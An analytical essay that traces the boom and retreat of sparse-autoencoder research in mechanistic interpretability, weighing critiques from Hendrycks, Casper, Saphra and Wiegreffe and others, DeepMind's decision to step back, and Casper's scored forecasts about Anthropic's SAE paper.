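Hendrycks made his full case in May 2025, two months after DeepMind's announcement, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if so short an explanation captured everything important, the model could probably be far smaller. They conclude that a short explanation will leave out unusual cases,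 which are often where the dangers lie. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do instead of tracking individual molecules.

However, an SAE's dictionary is not a short explanation. Anthropic's largest had 34 million latents, and a researcher consults only those active on a given text. The method needs short explanations of particular behaviours, which may exist even if no short explanation of the whole model does. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts were less likely to have a latent. Even a huge dictionary therefore tends to miss the cases that worry Hendrycks most.

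Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Its practitioners look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then use these patterns to monitor or change the model. But an SAE's dictionary entries are also patterns across many neurons, so the argument from complexity does not favour either method. The main difference is that representation engineers, like people who train probes, start with a property they care about. The best evidence for this approach comes from experiments such as AxBench, in which simple directions built from labelled texts beat SAE latents.

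Readers of the article on LessWrong asked why researchers could not use both methods. Some cited Anthropic's attribution graphs, in which editing latents changed a model's answer about the state containing Dallas. One commenter noted that to replace Texas with China, Anthropic's researchers had multiplied the China latents by eight and the Texas latents by minus two. If the latents had separated the two concepts cleanly, the commenter argued, setting the Texas latents to zero should have been enough. The edit worked, but its size suggests that the latents captured each concept imperfectly.

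The other half of the article lists earlier disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model's decision, barely changed in one test when experimenters set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task, and the team's explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. From cases like these, Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

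Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who worked on AxBench, disputes such claims in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. His examples include a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. Anthropic's researchers later studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to help predict the next one. That work led to better designs for another kind of language model. Potts's examples refute the claim that interpretability has produced nothing, and the work on induction heads is a case in which following Anthropic was useful. But none of his examples involves SAEs, and most improved models' performance, which was not the purpose of Anthropic's safety research.

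Hendrycks and Hiscott say attention to interpretability should follow its track record but has instead depended heavily on the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In April 2025, a month before their article, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more interpretability research and comparing its goal to an MRI scan for AI. The essay shows that Anthropic's leadership promoted the field, but it came after the SAE boom. Hendrycks and Hiscott's article gives no funding figures and no example of a researcher whose choice depended on funding.

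### Publicity

The most detailed complaint about publicity came at the height of the boom, on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII* (2024), a post in a long series on interpretability, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper called the experiments brilliant but objected that Anthropic had shown hand-picked examples and had not compared SAEs with competing methods. He also noted that Anthropic did not mention the 2021 result on BERT, which seemed to cast doubt on its own way of interpreting latents. Peer review usually catches such omissions, he wrote, but Anthropic did not use it. Instead, the company and its staff promoted each paper online, and the *New York Times* ran an article about this one the same day.

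Casper had begun to suspect that the work was "safety washing", doing more for Anthropic's reputation than for safety. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, commented that people systematically overrated the interpretability team's papers and that the team could do more to prevent this. He thought exaggerated confidence was especially harmful in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous faults.

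The debate also covered a letter in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Casper thought Anthropic's headlines helped create such misconceptions. Nanda blamed the firm, not Anthropic. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had never claimed to have solved the problem.

Chris Leong defended the paper on other grounds. He argued that it was important to know whether the method worked on larger models, and that outsiders could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. He also thought that eye-catching results help build interest in interpretability. Leong said he would come closer to Casper's view if Anthropic had not made significant progress on evaluating its methods within a year.

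The exchange is good evidence that the publicity was intense and that people in the community noticed it. It is weaker evidence that publicity caused the convergence, because Anthropic's first SAE paper had already prompted replications and follow-up work the previous autumn. Casper's criticism was also prominent. His post has 157 points, more than almost any post about SAEs, and LessWrong's moderators promoted it.

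### A separate culture

Other critics blame the community's isolation. One mechanistic interpretability researcher wrote online that the field's bubble was real and that they had lived in it. They thought SAE work from outside the big companies probably interested only other interpretability researchers, who had chosen the same problems. If so, those researchers' approval would be weak evidence that the problems mattered. The researcher added that niche work can still be valuable. Researchers in other areas have since used SAEs to search documents and form hypotheses about texts.

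In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain how this separate community formed. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been examining neural language models since at least 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. Olah, then working on image models, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his approach from saliency maps. His group then moved to language models and attracted newcomers, many of them worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, these newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums that many NLP researchers did not read. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI.

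Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the mechanistic interpretability community. They cite 11 works that followed Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper, then list seven earlier NLP works on sparse encoding. The incentives they describe are students' need for advisers, millions in grants from charities linked to effective altruism, and student societies at elite universities that discussed the subject over free food.

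Their account supports the claim that Anthropic's attention helped set the agenda, but they do not say that choosing SAEs was a mistake. They attribute the follow-up work to "promising results" and credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They assign papers to the two communities by each author's network and background, so their paper is a useful history of those networks but cannot show whether a typical member would have chosen differently after reading the older work.

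The older work contained relevant warnings. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and had begun to demand proper baselines. A critic on LessWrong argued that mechanistic interpretability repeatedly failed in the same ways as the approaches it had tried to distance itself from, and that its researchers ignored the literature on those failures. The criticism applies to automated label scores, which Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 to be about as high for untrained models as for trained ones.

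A participant in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* replied that researchers had been training SAEs on models with random weights since Anthropic's first paper. Anthropic did run that control, which rebuts the charge that nobody had thought of the problem, but later researchers still relied on automated scores that could miss it.

Neglect of older work was evidently not limited to admirers of Olah, since Hendrycks is vulnerable to the same complaint. He, Andy Zou and others wrote a paper on reading and controlling models through their representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, who wrote in 2023 that the paper failed to engage with five years of earlier research.

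### No score to end a bad idea

A LessWrong writer argued that methods can become popular in interpretability without admiration playing a part, because plausible stories are enough when no score measures whether people now understand a network. In most of machine learning, a poor idea fails publicly because it scores badly on a shared benchmark. As an example, the writer cited a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip. The methods produced convincing patterns that did not show how the chip works.

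The writer agreed with a proposal to test methods on networks whose workings are already known, but saw a difficulty. Researchers can't be sure what algorithm a realistically trained network has learned, and a network forced to learn a chosen algorithm may no longer resemble real ones.

SAE researchers did have reconstruction scores to improve, but Google DeepMind's team later wrote that it was unclear how to interpret them. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller error allowed people to do. Researchers also could have used ordinary labelled data to test whether SAEs detect harmful requests better than probes do, without a benchmark for understanding. The lack of such a benchmark explains why the field could argue for so long about whether latents were true features, but not why practical tests came so late.

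### The popular mentor

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of excited young people he mentored. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda's 50 junior researchers are a large group in a field of that size, although some of them worked on other subjects.

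Garriga-Alonso bases this on his impressions, not on a count or interviews, and he gets some of the history wrong. For instance, he places Cunningham and colleagues at Conjecture, though their paper lists other organisations. He says he did not follow the excitement in 2024. His account fits what is known about the mentoring programme, but it cannot show that Nanda's students would have chosen something else without him. Some of those students also produced the strongest evidence against SAEs.

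Nanda himself seems to have been uneasy about this kind of influence. Four days before his team's announcement, he published "Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes", arguing that a talented researcher may still give bad advice about what a field should do. The post has 288 points, but it is a little awkward for readers to accept a warning against deferring to successful researchers from a successful researcher.

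Garriga-Alonso thinks that the boom owed much to personality, but that the later rejection is an overcorrection. He says people now tell him that SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else. He replies that fully understanding a model requires finding its concepts, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Many latents are readable, and researchers can track what an SAE misses, as they do in attribution graphs. He reads Heap's experiment mainly as evidence that automated labelling is poor, and expects labelling to improve as AI does. SAEs might also work better if they used information from earlier tokens or if researchers found a better theory of how models represent concepts.

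Poor descriptions of latents cannot explain why SAEs did worse than probes, because Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's team selected latents using labelled data and did not need the descriptions. Garriga-Alonso also admits that SAEs did not help his own research, which was on networks small enough to analyse by hand. His best point is that a method can be worth improving even when its current version does worse than the alternatives. DeepMind's team did not deny this, but said that fixable faults are very hard to tell apart from fundamental ones, and left the work of improving SAEs to others.

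### The case for the bet

DeepMind's team says it took up SAEs because they might provide a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other interpretability problems much easier. Smith and colleagues wrote that the research community's large investment "was most justified" while this seemed possible. They were defending the investment as a gamble, so its failure does not show that it was unwise.

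Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of ordinary interpretability research is worth 1 unit. A year on SAEs is worth 20 if they transform the field and 0.2 if they do not, because some tools and lessons remain. SAE research is then the better choice if the chance p of a transformation is more than about 4%, the point at which 20p + 0.2(1 − p) exceeds 1.

Hendrycks's list of failures is a reason for low expectations, but not necessarily for expectations that low. Hendrycks and Hiscott give four disappointing cases before SAEs. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from few trials, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, so no successes in four trials gives 1/6, or about 17%. At that chance, a year on SAEs is worth 3.5 units, far more than ordinary research. If a transformation were worth only 5 units, the two choices would be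 worth the same. Someone who accepted Hendrycks's list as a fair sample could still have chosen to work on SAEs, unless they also doubted that success would be worth much. His argument about complexity matters more here than his list, because it is a reason to doubt the value of success.

The same numbers can justify leaving. If the negative results from different groups had been fully independent, the rough calculation for DeepMind's decision would cut the odds of a large advance to 15% of their starting value. The chance would fall from 17% to about 3%, and a year on SAEs would be worth 0.8 units, less than ordinary research. If the studies overlapped enough that the odds fell only to 39% of their starting value, the chance would be about 7% and the year would still be worth 1.6 units. Two people who agreed on everything else could therefore disagree about leaving because they judged the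 independence of the evidence differently.

Trying the method on a small model took few resources, which also supports the defence. So does the timing, since few research fields abandon a favourite method so quickly. In December 2024, Nanda gave a workshop talk on the evidence, *Sparse Autoencoders*, which was due to cover the method's biggest problems. His team stepped back from the method the following March, 17 months after Anthropic's first SAE paper and a little over two years after Conjecture's report.

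However, DeepMind's team ran the most informative tests only after the huge computing effort of Gemma Scope. One of them, the comparison with probes, needed only a few thousand labelled prompts. The team admits to "significant tactical errors" and believes it would have progressed much faster if it had started with practical tasks.

A good bet for one team is not a good bet for every team, since each extra researcher adds less to the chance of success. DeepMind's team said it stepped back because SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the whole field's investment. The team can therefore defend the original bet and still think too many people made it.

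### Was the outcome foreseeable?

Hendrycks has a record of scepticism about interpretability. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, he explained that he and his colleagues had chosen specific transparency problems over a broad call for interpretability because the specific problems were more tractable and neglected. That is a judgement that the broader field was more crowded and difficult, not a forecast that it would fail. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) then included transparency among its four main areas and discussed criticisms of each. Both works predate Conjecture's first report on SAEs, so neither can be read as a prediction of how that method would perform.

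General objections to interpretability were also public before Anthropic's SAE papers. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posted *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which challenged the usual arguments that interpretability would make AI safer. He thanked Nanda and Casper, among others, for feedback on it, so Nanda knew these objections when he committed his team to SAEs. But Nanda could reasonably have thought that a promising new method weakened them.

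Casper's forecasts are the most useful evidence because he made them in advance and gave them probabilities. On 5 May 2024, he listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. A prediction market on Manifold later reproduced the list.

| Casper's forecast for the paper | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect latents and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
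| Researchers change behaviour with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| SAEs compete with other methods at removing a harmful behaviour found in their training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through latents beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| A model running through an SAE loses unwanted abilities on unfamiliar inputs | 20% | No |
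| Reconstruction errors reveal unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Training against disturbances to the latents | 10% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a fault absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Researchers make edits that they did not choose to suit the latents | 5% | No |

The three achievements he thought more likely than not all happened, and none of the other seven did. He nevertheless concluded that the paper had underperformed. His probabilities add up to 3.74 expected achievements and Anthropic managed three, for a score of −0.74. That shortfall is small, because his own figures gave about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven less likely achievements would happen, if they were independent. He correctly predicted that Anthropic would produce striking demonstrations without showing that SAEs were competitive.

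Later in 2024, however, Casper became optimistic about practical uses. Nanda had set up a public forecast on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought its 63% probability was surprisingly low. The regular-expression experiment that appeared soon afterwards was roughly the kind of success he expected, but it remained an exception. Casper had insisted on practical tests more than any other critic, yet he did not foresee how badly SAEs would do in them. DeepMind's team did not foresee its own negative result either.

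Hendrycks's claim that the problems were foreseeable is therefore fair about the lack of evidence for usefulness, which critics pointed out while the boom was still growing. It is closer to hindsight about sparse autoencoders losing to probes and simple steering, which none of these critics specifically predicted. Saphra and Wiegreffe came closest to predicting what researchers would do. In October 2024 they wrote that the AI safety community's consensus might one day turn against mechanistic interpretability, and that many researchers and some of the funding would then leave while others carried on with the work.
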